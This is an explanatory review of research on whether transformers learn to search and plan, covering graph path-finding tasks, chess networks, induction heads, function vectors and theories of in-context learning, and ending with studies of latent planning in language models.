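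They trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a recurrent model without attention. Each training set had 200,000 graphs of one shape with different labels. The models fitted these graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than guessing an arm at random. Their accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms, or 50% for two arms and 20% for five. They also gave the models a random neighbour of the start node as the first step of the answer. In nearly every case, the models followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

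Two changes helped the models solve the task. The first was to have them write the path backwards, as 4, 7, 2, 8, 5. Each step then took a single lookup, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. The second was to hide the true path during training, so that the models had to predict every node from the prompt alone. Most models couldn't fit the data this way, but they succeeded on some of the easier graphs, where they learned the nodes nearest the goal first. Models also solve the task when trained to predict other information about the future, as in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*.

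### What makes it hard

Later experiments confirmed the failure but cast doubt on the explanation. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, trained transformers to output only the first node of the path. They had no shortcut to learn because there were no later nodes to predict, yet they still failed. Bachmann and Nagarajan, who ran the same test, claim that the shortcut uses up information the model needs, not that it blocks learning directly. The result is consistent with that claim, but it also shows that the first node is too hard to learn by itself, even without a shortcut.

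A second paper by Frydenlund, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), showed that small changes to the data make the task learnable with ordinary teacher forcing. One change was to let the goal be any node on the arm instead of only the last one. In the example, finding the first step, 8, takes one lookup if the goal is 2 and two if the goal is 7. A model can learn the short cases first, then extend the method one step at a time. The shortcut is still available for the later nodes, so learning the task doesn't require removing it. Training on arms of different lengths helped for the same reason, as did training on certain trees and hiding some of the true nodes.

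Frydenlund also questions whether planning is what makes the task hard. In another experiment, the models first had to write down each arm's first node together with its last node, which requires following every arm but not choosing one. The models learned to list the correct first nodes but usually failed to pair them with the right ends, and only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task. This suggests that the hard part is linking shuffled edges into a chain. A weaker form of Bachmann and Nagarajan's objection to the training method still holds, which is that next-token training fails on this task when every example requires the full chain. However, none of Frydenlund's remedies worked well on larger graphs, so they only weakly support the further claim that complex planning tasks will be largely free of the problem.

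*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured the longest chain a model can discover without easier examples. The researchers trained each model to output only the first node, on graphs whose arms all had the same length. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned the task when the arms had three nodes after the start and failed when they had four. Making it larger didn't help. The smallest graphs in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments had arms of four nodes, so the complete failure they observed may be partly because they tested no shorter arms.

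In networks that succeeded on graphs with at least three arms, attention concentrated on the edges between the goal and the start, moving backward from layer to layer. This fits tracing back from the goal, which finds the right arm without considering the others. Much larger pretrained models, fine-tuned in the same way, could be trained successfully only up to five nodes. Models trained on five nodes could handle up to eight, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight never did better than chance. The obstacle was therefore learning the method, rather than applying it to more nodes.

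Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, removed the shortcut by making every node branch in two. On two-arm stars, models trained on next-token prediction stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of data. On the trees, accuracy improved with more data and larger models. They attribute the improvement to the absence of the shortcut, but it could also come from the easier versions of the problem that trees contain, since a choice close to the goal needs little lookahead.

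### A search algorithm inside the network

A transformer might learn to search graphs in general if its training data includes the easier cases. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) tested this on directed graphs without loops. The model received a graph, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a path between them. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

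In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away. A network trained on these graphs did badly at larger lookaheads, even those that occurred in its training data. The researchers therefore built a balanced dataset in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple cues didn't reveal the answer. After 883 million examples, a six-layer transformer was almost perfect on new graphs of every kind they tested.

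They then tried to reconstruct its algorithm. They changed individual attention weights to find which ones affected the answer, and changed parts of the input to find what information those weights depended on. The results suggested a method they call path merging, in which each node's vector stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. In a chain A → B → C → D → E, A's set might start with B, and C's with D. After one merge, A's set contains B and C, and C's contains D and E. Merging those two sets gives A all four. The distance covered can double with each layer, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the path length. Their analysis identified path merging in almost all the examples from the trained networks, but not in a network with random weights.

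This is the best evidence so far that a transformer can learn a general graph algorithm from examples of its answers. It is less clear whether the network is searching in the strict sense. If it computes reachable sets for every node at once, as the researchers propose, it evaluates the wrong branches as well as the right one. But they counted an example as explained if they could trace the merges along the correct path, and a network that only worked backward from the goal could also meet that criterion.

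The networks also didn't always merge the largest sets available, since they had more layers than the training graphs required. This would explain why a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

Search was much harder to learn on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 networks with different random starting weights for each maximum graph size. As the size rose, the share that learned the task fell towards zero. Larger networks reached an early plateau faster, but on average they needed no less data to get from there to the solution. The researchers conclude that scale alone won't produce robust search, though they allow that much larger models might behave differently. Their main networks were tiny and, unlike ordinary language models, used attention in both directions and predicted a single node. Networks with the usual one-way attention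 had the same difficulty.

### Writing the search out

A model that writes down its search has less to compute for each token. In depth-first search, it follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then returns to the last node with an unexplored branch. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that two attention layers are enough to choose each step. The first layer brings the two ends of each edge together at one position, and the second picks an edge from the current node to an unvisited one. With N nodes, the information that each layer must carry to a position grows only slightly faster than N. A single layer would need to carry an amount proportional to N², because it can't bring the ends of each edge together first.

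They also prove that an idealised form of gradient descent finds the two-layer solution when the training data consist of suitably chosen search traces, and that this learned solution works on new graphs. Additional layers could let the model check some distance ahead before it commits to a branch. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can check 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, so six layers give 9 steps. This last result shows only that suitable weights exist, so training may not find them.

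Writing out the search steps helps models a great deal in some settings. Xu and colleagues trained models on examples that traced the path back from the goal, and the models solved star graphs with arms of 20 nodes within 20 training updates. Saparov and colleagues found that three layers were enough for depth-first search at every graph size they tried, but training still became harder as the graphs grew. Their graphs had dead ends and several routes, so a model had to keep track of which nodes it had visited, whereas tracing back along a star involves no choices.

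The form of the written search also matters. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained on two kinds of search traces for shortest-path problems. One kind stored the best route to each intermediate node and reused it, while the other explored routes one after another with much backtracking. Models trained on the second kind generalised better and predicted each next token with higher confidence, even though the traces contained unnecessary steps. Next-token training can therefore favour a search whose steps are easy to predict over a more efficient one.

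### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess engines usually combine a neural network with a separate program that explores possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network without that program. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and gives a probability to every legal move in one forward pass.

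The researchers wanted positions that are hard to judge at a glance, so from 900,000 puzzles they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should hold information about the rook's move to h4 while it is still choosing the first move.

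To test this, the researchers ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activations for one square into the run on the original puzzle. Doing this in the tenth layer for the square of the player's second move lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The unrelated square with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the odds less, on average by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 37%.

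One attention head often carried information from the square of that later move to the square of the first one. Setting the attention weight between these two squares to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, larger than removing all the head's other 4,095 weights together. A probe could predict the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

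The interventions show that Leela uses information about a later move to choose the present one. But they used positions selected to need look-ahead and followed only the best line of play. They don't show Leela evaluating a second line and rejecting it, so they are evidence of planning ahead but not of search in the strict sense. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) also reports that the network's learned preferences for certain moves, called priors, can override look-ahead.

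### Strong play without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine. For each of 15.3 billion combinations of a position and a move, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the player's chance of winning. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict which of 128 ranges the estimate fell into. To play, a program ran the network once for every legal move and chose the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The program searched only one move deep, and nothing outside the network examined the opponent's replies.

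| Player | Explores replies with a separate program | Rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, move-choosing network alone | No | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | Yes | 2713 | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | No | 1755 | 66.5% |

Against human players in fast online games, the transformer reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions occurred in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the network learned an approximate version of Stockfish's calculation. But we can't tell from its playing strength, or from its remaining gap to Stockfish, whether it looks several moves ahead internally or recognises many patterns that usually go with winning positions.

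Neither network trained on text. Leela trained on games it played against itself, with a search program choosing every move, and the other transformer learned directly from Stockfish's estimates. In both cases, a program had already done the search, and the network learned to predict the result. The two projects show that one forward pass of a transformer can replace much of an explicit search, and that it can include look-ahead. Text about chess helps far less, because it mostly records the moves people made without evaluating the alternatives. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the only language model in the comparison, was much weaker, but it differed from the others in too many ways to isolate the effect of its training data.

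### When a shortcut displaces search

Adding harder training examples can push a network towards a heuristic instead of a search algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether a path joins two nodes in graphs whose diameter, the greatest distance between connected nodes, is at most 3^L. Training on graphs within this limit pushes the network towards the correct algorithm. Graphs beyond it push the network towards a rule based on how many edges each node has, presumably because a path is more likely to join well-connected nodes and the algorithm can't reach far enough to give the answer. When the researchers removed the graphs beyond the limit from the training data, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too.

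A network is thus most likely to learn a shortcut when learning only part of the full method doesn't lower the loss, as in the original path-star task, or when it has too few layers to carry out the full method. It also learns the shortcut when problems that need the full method are rare, as in Saparov and colleagues' random graphs. Frydenlund's models learned to trace the arm even though the lookup was still available, because each additional step they mastered solved more of the training problems and lowered the loss.

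Ordinary text has features of both situations. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that next-token training will produce poor storytellers, because a novelist has to plan the backstory that resolves a conflict before writing the conflict, while a model can predict the resolution from the pages before it. But text also contains short anecdotes, two-line proofs and other small problems from which a model could learn to look ahead a little and then further. Problems that require a long unwritten chain of steps are probably much rarer, and text offers many easier cues. If the experiments on graphs are a guide, models trained on text should learn short look-ahead more reliably than long, and should need to write down their steps for longer searches.

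## Large language models: how they learn from examples in the prompt

Researchers designed the training data for the small networks in these experiments, and often included little besides the task itself. Large language models train on ordinary text, but they can also pick up a task from a prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:", a capable base model will usually continue with "Nairobi". A prompt that contains a few examples like this is called a few-shot prompt.

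English has no exact reference predictor, so researchers rely mainly on ablation, probes and comparisons of behaviour. In an ablation, they disable a component, often by replacing its output with its average output, and measure what the model can no longer do. A failure shows that the model needed the component but not what it computed. If nothing fails, other components may have taken over. Probes can show that the activations contain some quantity, but researchers have to know which one to look for, and in a large model they often don't. Comparing behaviour can rule out an algorithm whose outputs differ from the model's, but matching outputs don't confirm that the model uses that algorithm.

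### Induction heads

Suppose a text contains the tokens A B, and A later appears again. An induction head raises the model's predicted probability that B comes next. This mechanism uses two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of B also records that A came before. When A reappears, the second head attends to the position that records A as the preceding token and raises the probability of the token there, which is B. This works whatever A and B are, so researchers identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice. Stored knowledge about text can't help the model predict the repeat.

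Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They studied 34 transformers during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, at the same time as the models suddenly got better at using context. Changes to the architecture that affected when the heads could form also shifted the timing of this improvement to match. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Some of the heads also completed patterns in which the earlier tokens only resembled the current ones.

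The researchers called their evidence preliminary and indirect. It was causal for small models but mostly correlational for large ones, where something else that develops at the same time could explain the improvement. Their measure of in-context learning was also broad. They compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th, which captures any benefit from earlier text, including repeated names and a familiar topic. A model could improve on this measure without getting better at few-shot prompts.

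Later work showed that an induction head can do more than copy. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous two. The trained networks gave some weight to earlier places that only partly matched the most recent symbols, and the weight grew exponentially with the number of matching symbols. Counting only what followed exact matches would be unreliable in a short sequence, because the same two symbols may have appeared together only once before or not at all.

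For example, suppose each matching symbol multiplies the weight by 3. Both symbols match at one earlier place, which is followed by C. One symbol matches at two places and neither matches at three, and D follows all five. The probability of C is then

9/(9 + 2×3 + 3×1) = 0.5,

whereas exact matching would give it a probability of 1.

The networks could also use the special token that many models place at the start of every sequence. Attention to this token has the effect of adding a constant to each symbol's count. With five possible symbols, one exact match followed by C, and a constant of 1, C gets a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 5) = 1/3. This is the Bayesian prediction if every set of transition probabilities was equally likely beforehand, and the trained networks came close to it on data of that kind. An induction head can therefore approximate Bayesian prediction, so finding one doesn't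 show whether a model retrieves or infers. These experiments used five symbols and no natural text, so they don't show how the heads in large language models weigh partial matches.

### Function vectors

In 2023, two groups found another mechanism, this time in pretrained language models. It is a compact representation of a task that researchers can take from one set of prompts and add to another. Hendel, Geva and Globerson called it a task vector. Todd and colleagues introduced the more common name, function vector, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*.

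Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word. Researchers run the model on many prompts with examples such as "hot: cold". For each of a few selected attention heads, they average the output at the end of the prompt across all the prompts, then add up these averages. They add the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt that has a new word but no useful examples. If the method works, the model gives that word's opposite.

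To find the right heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with that head's average output on intact prompts. A head gets a high score if the replacement raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that the vector's effect almost disappears when it is added in a late layer. A vector that directly made certain words more likely should still work there, so the result suggests that the vector specifies the task and later layers carry it out. Shifting the representation of "hot" by a fixed amount towards "cold" may explain part of the effect, but the paper reports that it doesn't explain all of it. The effect was strongest in the largest models, which also had the sharpest drop in late layers.

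Function vectors fit the theory that a prompt helps a model recognise a task it already knows. The examples about France and Japan contain no information about Nairobi, so the model must have learned in pretraining that Nairobi is Kenya's capital. The prompt only has to indicate that the answer should be a capital city. But a function vector could also represent a rule that the model has just worked out from the examples, so finding one doesn't show whether the model averaged over possible tasks, fitted a new rule or retrieved a familiar one.

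### Which heads matter

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they took the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the others. Still, a typical head in one group scored higher on the other group's measure than about 90% of the model's heads.

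Disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy, as earlier studies had found, but some of those heads also carried function vectors. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment without disabling any head in the top 2% on the other measure. They tested the models on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

| Heads disabled | Few-shot accuracy | Benefit of long context on ordinary text |
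|---|---|---|
| Induction heads without strong function-vector scores | Little effect; similar to disabling random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads without strong induction scores | Large fall, especially in larger models | Smaller effect in models above 345 million parameters |

The last column is the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. Induction heads do help larger models predict later tokens from earlier ones, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. But induction heads don't appear to be the main reason larger models can learn a task from examples. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy, so a conclusion drawn from small models would have been misleading.

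The comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads because they improved answers to few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads for their attention patterns on random tokens, so we would expect the function-vector heads to matter more for few-shot prompts. They reduced this problem by using some tasks to select the heads and others to test the ablations. The result is good evidence that function-vector heads are necessary on a range of tasks, but ablation can't show how they identify the task from the examples.

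Induction heads may still be important during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, when few-shot accuracy also started to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened until the end of training. Many of them had behaved like induction heads earlier, but the final induction heads had never had high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. To test this, researchers would have to suppress induction during training and see whether function vectors still developed.

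### Gradient descent in pretrained models

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer trained on regression problems can fit a model to the examples in its prompt by gradient descent. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made a similar claim about language models trained on ordinary text. They described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, in which attention to the examples has the same effect as updating the weights.

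Their argument starts from attention without the softmax. For a query q, the layer's output is

W₀q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (W₀ + Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q.

Here W₀ stands for the effect of the tokens in the question, and the sum runs over the tokens in the examples, with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ. The examples therefore act like an addition to a weight matrix. Gradient descent on a linear layer changes the weights by a sum of the same form, Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is a training input and eᵢ is a multiple of the error signal for that input.

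The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the model performs gradient descent. The equation holds for any keys and values, including those in a layer with random weights. An update counts as gradient descent only if the values correspond to errors on some objective. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each value is the error of a starting prediction. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" by analogy, but don't identify an objective that these meta-gradients would reduce. They also acknowledge that ordinary attention, which includes the softmax, may work in a more complicated way.

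Their experiments compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six classification tasks. To make the comparison close, they fine-tuned only the matrices that produce keys and values, and trained on each prompt example once, in the same order. They found several similarities:

- Of the questions that fine-tuning corrected, in-context learning also answered 86% correctly in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.
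- The two methods changed the attention layers' outputs in somewhat similar directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, where 1 would mean identical directions and random changes scored about zero.
- In the smaller model, the attention scores within the question had a similarity of 0.44 to those of the fine-tuned model, compared with 0.34 to those of the original.

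The overlap in correct answers is hard to interpret when in-context learning answers most questions correctly anyway. On one sentiment task, the smaller model answered 93% of all questions correctly from a prompt and 92% of the questions that fine-tuning had corrected. On another, the figures were 45% and 67%, which is better evidence that the two methods helped with the same questions. But two methods that improve performance on the same task will probably share some correct answers and change the activations in related ways, whatever algorithms they use. Random changes are therefore too weak a comparison, and a better control would be a method that improves the model without gradients.

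Dai and colleagues also used their analogy to design a new kind of attention. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, carries part of each earlier update forward. They added a similar running average to attention, which raised a 350-million-parameter model's average accuracy on six few-shot tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also gives recent tokens more influence, which the researchers note can help language models, so the improvement doesn't show that the original attention was performing gradient descent.

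### The case against the equivalence

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) separates two claims. The first is that some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task. The second is that ordinary pretraining on text produces such weights, for any task. Von Oswald and colleagues' experiments support the first claim but provide little evidence about the second, because they trained their networks on the kind of problem the networks later solved.

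Shen and colleagues first compared the published constructions with the weights of real models. In one construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. The real matrices had far fewer entries near zero. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the construction than it seems, because a network could perform the same computation in a rotated coordinate system, where hardly any entries would be zero.

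Their argument from the order of the examples is stronger. Gradient descent that averages the error over all the examples gives the same result in any order. But LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when the researchers rearranged eight examples in its prompt, and they changed more than those of models fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, even though those methods can depend on order. This rules out an exact match with gradient descent on the whole set of examples, but not an approximate one, because later positions in a transformer can use more of the examples than earlier ones, which could make almost any algorithm depend on order.

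The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples from each prompt and compared the results with in-context learning on four classification tasks. They used one to eight examples and several learning rates. Some runs updated the whole model, and others updated only the value matrix in a single layer, where earlier work suggested an internal model might be located. In-context learning was usually more accurate and improved faster with more examples. On a news classification task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%.

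They also compared the ten most probable next tokens under each method. Two prompts with the same examples in different orders shared many more of these tokens with each other than either did with fine-tuning. However, models fine-tuned with different learning rates or for different lengths of time also shared few of them. Since two runs of gradient descent can differ this much, the mismatch between in-context learning and fine-tuning is only moderate evidence that in-context learning uses an algorithm other than gradient descent.

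The experiments count against the strong claim that a pretrained model responds to examples as if it had been fine-tuned on them. Transformers can, however, perform gradient descent on a small internal model, and can learn to do so from suitable data. Parts of a large language model might do something similar for some tasks. Shen and colleagues couldn't test every set of weights that might hold such an internal model, and they describe the equivalence with gradient descent as an open hypothesis. A convincing test would have to identify the internal model and its objective, then change one example and check that the internal model changed as predicted.

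Optimisation and retrieval may also be harder to separate than this dispute suggests. Von Oswald and colleagues propose that an induction head could be a special case of in-context gradient descent.

### A test of Bayesian prediction

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the Bayesian account without looking inside the models. Their test applies to exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as repeated tosses of one coin. A Bayesian predictor that treats data as exchangeable must satisfy the martingale condition, which means that its predictions stay the same on average when it adds data it has generated itself.

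Suppose a predictor starts with every possible bias of a coin equally likely and then receives three heads and one tail. It gives heads a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3 on the next toss. Now let it generate that toss and predict the one after. If it generates heads, which happens 2/3 of the time, its next prediction is 5/7. If it generates tails, the prediction is 4/7. The average is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3,

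the same as before. A predictor that gave 0.8 after generating heads and 0.6 after tails would have an average of 0.73. It would have become more confident of heads without receiving any new evidence about the coin.

Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, Mistral and versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, a sequence of observations, had them generate many continuations, and checked whether the averages stayed within the range expected from a Bayesian predictor. After 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a list of artificial patient records written in words.

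The researchers also measured how the models' uncertainty changed with more data. They estimated the coin's bias from each generated continuation, much as Aswadi and colleagues later did with small networks, and calculated the spread of the estimates. For a Bayesian predictor, the spread should shrink at a known rate as the prompt gets longer, but it shrank more slowly than that in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the expected rate, and these two had also satisfied the martingale condition best on coin tosses.

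Falck and colleagues' results show that these models aren't reliable Bayesian predictors of exchangeable data, which matters to anyone who wants to use one to fill in missing patients in a clinical trial. They conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian, but their test can't rule out every Bayesian account. Order usually matters in text, and a sequence of zeros and ones in a document might follow a pattern or change partway through. A Bayesian predictor that allowed for these possibilities wouldn't have to satisfy the condition. Xie and colleagues' theory also assumes sources in which order matters.

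Other features of the experiment limit what it shows about pretraining. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been instruction-tuned, which the researchers suggest may explain why they did worse than GPT-3 on coin tosses. Small errors can build up in long continuations, so the researchers focused on short ones and removed outliers. Passing the test would also be weak evidence of learning, because a predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 satisfies the condition without learning anything.

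Later experiments on small transformers show how much the result may depend on the training data. Feder and Urbanke trained networks on sources whose transition probabilities stayed fixed within each sequence, then tested them on sequences in which these probabilities changed after 256 tokens. A Bayesian predictor that assumes a fixed source keeps using evidence from before the change. The researchers calculated that this should add 0.345 bits to its loss per token by the 1,024th token, and the transformer's loss rose by 0.350 bits. As in their test with shuffled token labels, the network's predictions reflected the Bayesian predictor's mistaken assumption. Documents on the web often do change partway through, so training on them could teach a language model a different assumption. To find out whether that explains the failures, researchers could run the martingale test on models trained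 on text mixed with a known proportion of exchangeable sequences.

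## Large language models: whether they plan ahead

While processing one token, a language model could compute something that only helps it predict later tokens. The loss at each position scores only the prediction made there, but attention lets later positions use what the model computed at earlier ones. Training to reduce the loss at later positions can therefore also shape the earlier computation.

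### How later losses shape earlier computation

When a model predicts the tenth token of a text, attention lets it use vectors that it computed at earlier positions. If a different vector at the fourth position would have improved the prediction, gradient descent adjusts the weights to make such a vector more likely next time. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient of the total loss as

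Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, summed over all positions i ≤ j,

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j and θᵢ is the copy of the weights used at position i. (The copies are identical, but treating them as separate shows where each part of the gradient comes from.) The terms with i = j improve the prediction at the current position. The terms with i < j train the model to compute things that later positions can use.

Wu and colleagues propose two explanations for why a model's activations contain information about later text. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that only later predictions need. For example, it might start adding two numbers before the text reaches the equals sign, although the partial sum doesn't help it predict the words in between. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps the current prediction also helps later ones. For example, recognising that a text is in French helps the model predict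 the next word, and later positions can reuse the result.

### Training without those gradients

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues used myopic training, which removes the terms with i < j. A myopic model can still attend to earlier positions, but training never adjusts its computation there to improve a later prediction. If breadcrumbs are enough, the myopic model should predict almost as well as an ordinary one.

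They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x and a switch. The correct output is x when the switch is off and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions when it is on. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine at every position in its first layer and add up ten of them in its second. If it doesn't compute the sines in advance, its second layer has to compute all ten at once, which is much harder.

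In one version, the switch was on only 1% of the time, so the model would never need about 90% of the sines. The ordinary transformer still learned to compute them in advance. Its loss, divided by the fraction of the time the switch was on, was 0.096. The myopic transformer's was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter network, the same design as the smallest GPT-2, on passages of 64 tokens. Its average loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model was slightly better than the ordinary one at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the current prediction, and worse later.

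The difference between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, which have up to 2.8 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence, because Wu and colleagues started from checkpoints already pretrained in the ordinary way. The experiment therefore measured how well those models adapted to a short period of myopic training, not what they would have learned from scratch. All these models had trained only on text. The experiments used passages of 64 tokens, so they couldn't detect preparation over longer distances.

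A small benefit from pre-caching also doesn't rule out planning. Suppose a text begins "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that already represents "accountant" can use that to predict "an" instead of "a". Representing the later word reduces the loss on the very next token, so even myopic training encourages it. This is a small case of the soft Bellman result, in which correct next-token probabilities depend on how the text could continue. The stored sines, by contrast, are inputs to a later calculation and don't represent any planned output.

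### Decoding a future word

Researchers have used the word "planning" for three findings of very different strength:

- A probe can decode a future word from the activations.
- A represented future word steers the text, so that changing the representation changes both that word and the words leading up to it.
- The model represents several alternatives, evaluates them and chooses one.

Only the last of these is search.

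Decoding a model's later output from its activations is the easiest kind of evidence to produce and to misread. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though each step depends only on the previous number. They raise this objection to several studies, including *Parascopes* (2025), in which Nicky Pochinkov tried to decode a paragraph's topic from a model's residual stream just before the paragraph began.

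To test the objection, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second that introduced an animal. A probe trained on the activations at the end of the prompt could predict which animal Llama 3 8B would choose, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 in most layers. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The output switched to that animal less than 10% of the time in every model they tested. The probe had mostly found information that the models weren't using at that position, though they may have used similar information stored elsewhere in the prompt.

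In ordinary text, linear probes can't decode tokens very far ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the tokens that three large models would write. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than a guess based on word frequencies. They used only 1,000 training passages, so better probes might find more. How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that information about later tokens faded steadily in models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, but stayed comparatively high in models trained to find paths.

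### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming couplets are a good test of whether a word the model represents affects the text it writes, because the end of the first line limits the last word of the second line long before the model writes it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used couplets in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

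To see what happened in between, the researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to break Haiku's activations down into features. Ideally, each feature is active for only one concept. They found that features for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

When they then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", Haiku often ended the line with another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The earlier words changed too, with "a powerful" replacing "like a starving", which leads naturally to an animal. When they instead added a feature for "green", Haiku ended the line with "green", although the word neither rhymed nor fitted the context.

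This is direct evidence that a representation of a future word influenced the text before it. But *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, which outside researchers can't examine. Haiku had also been through post-training, so the examples don't show that next-token prediction alone produces this ability.

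### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They define latent planning as having a representation that causes the model to write a particular later word (forward planning) and also to write earlier words that suit the later one (backward planning). A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but that isn't backward planning, because the model can predict "is" without knowing the answer.

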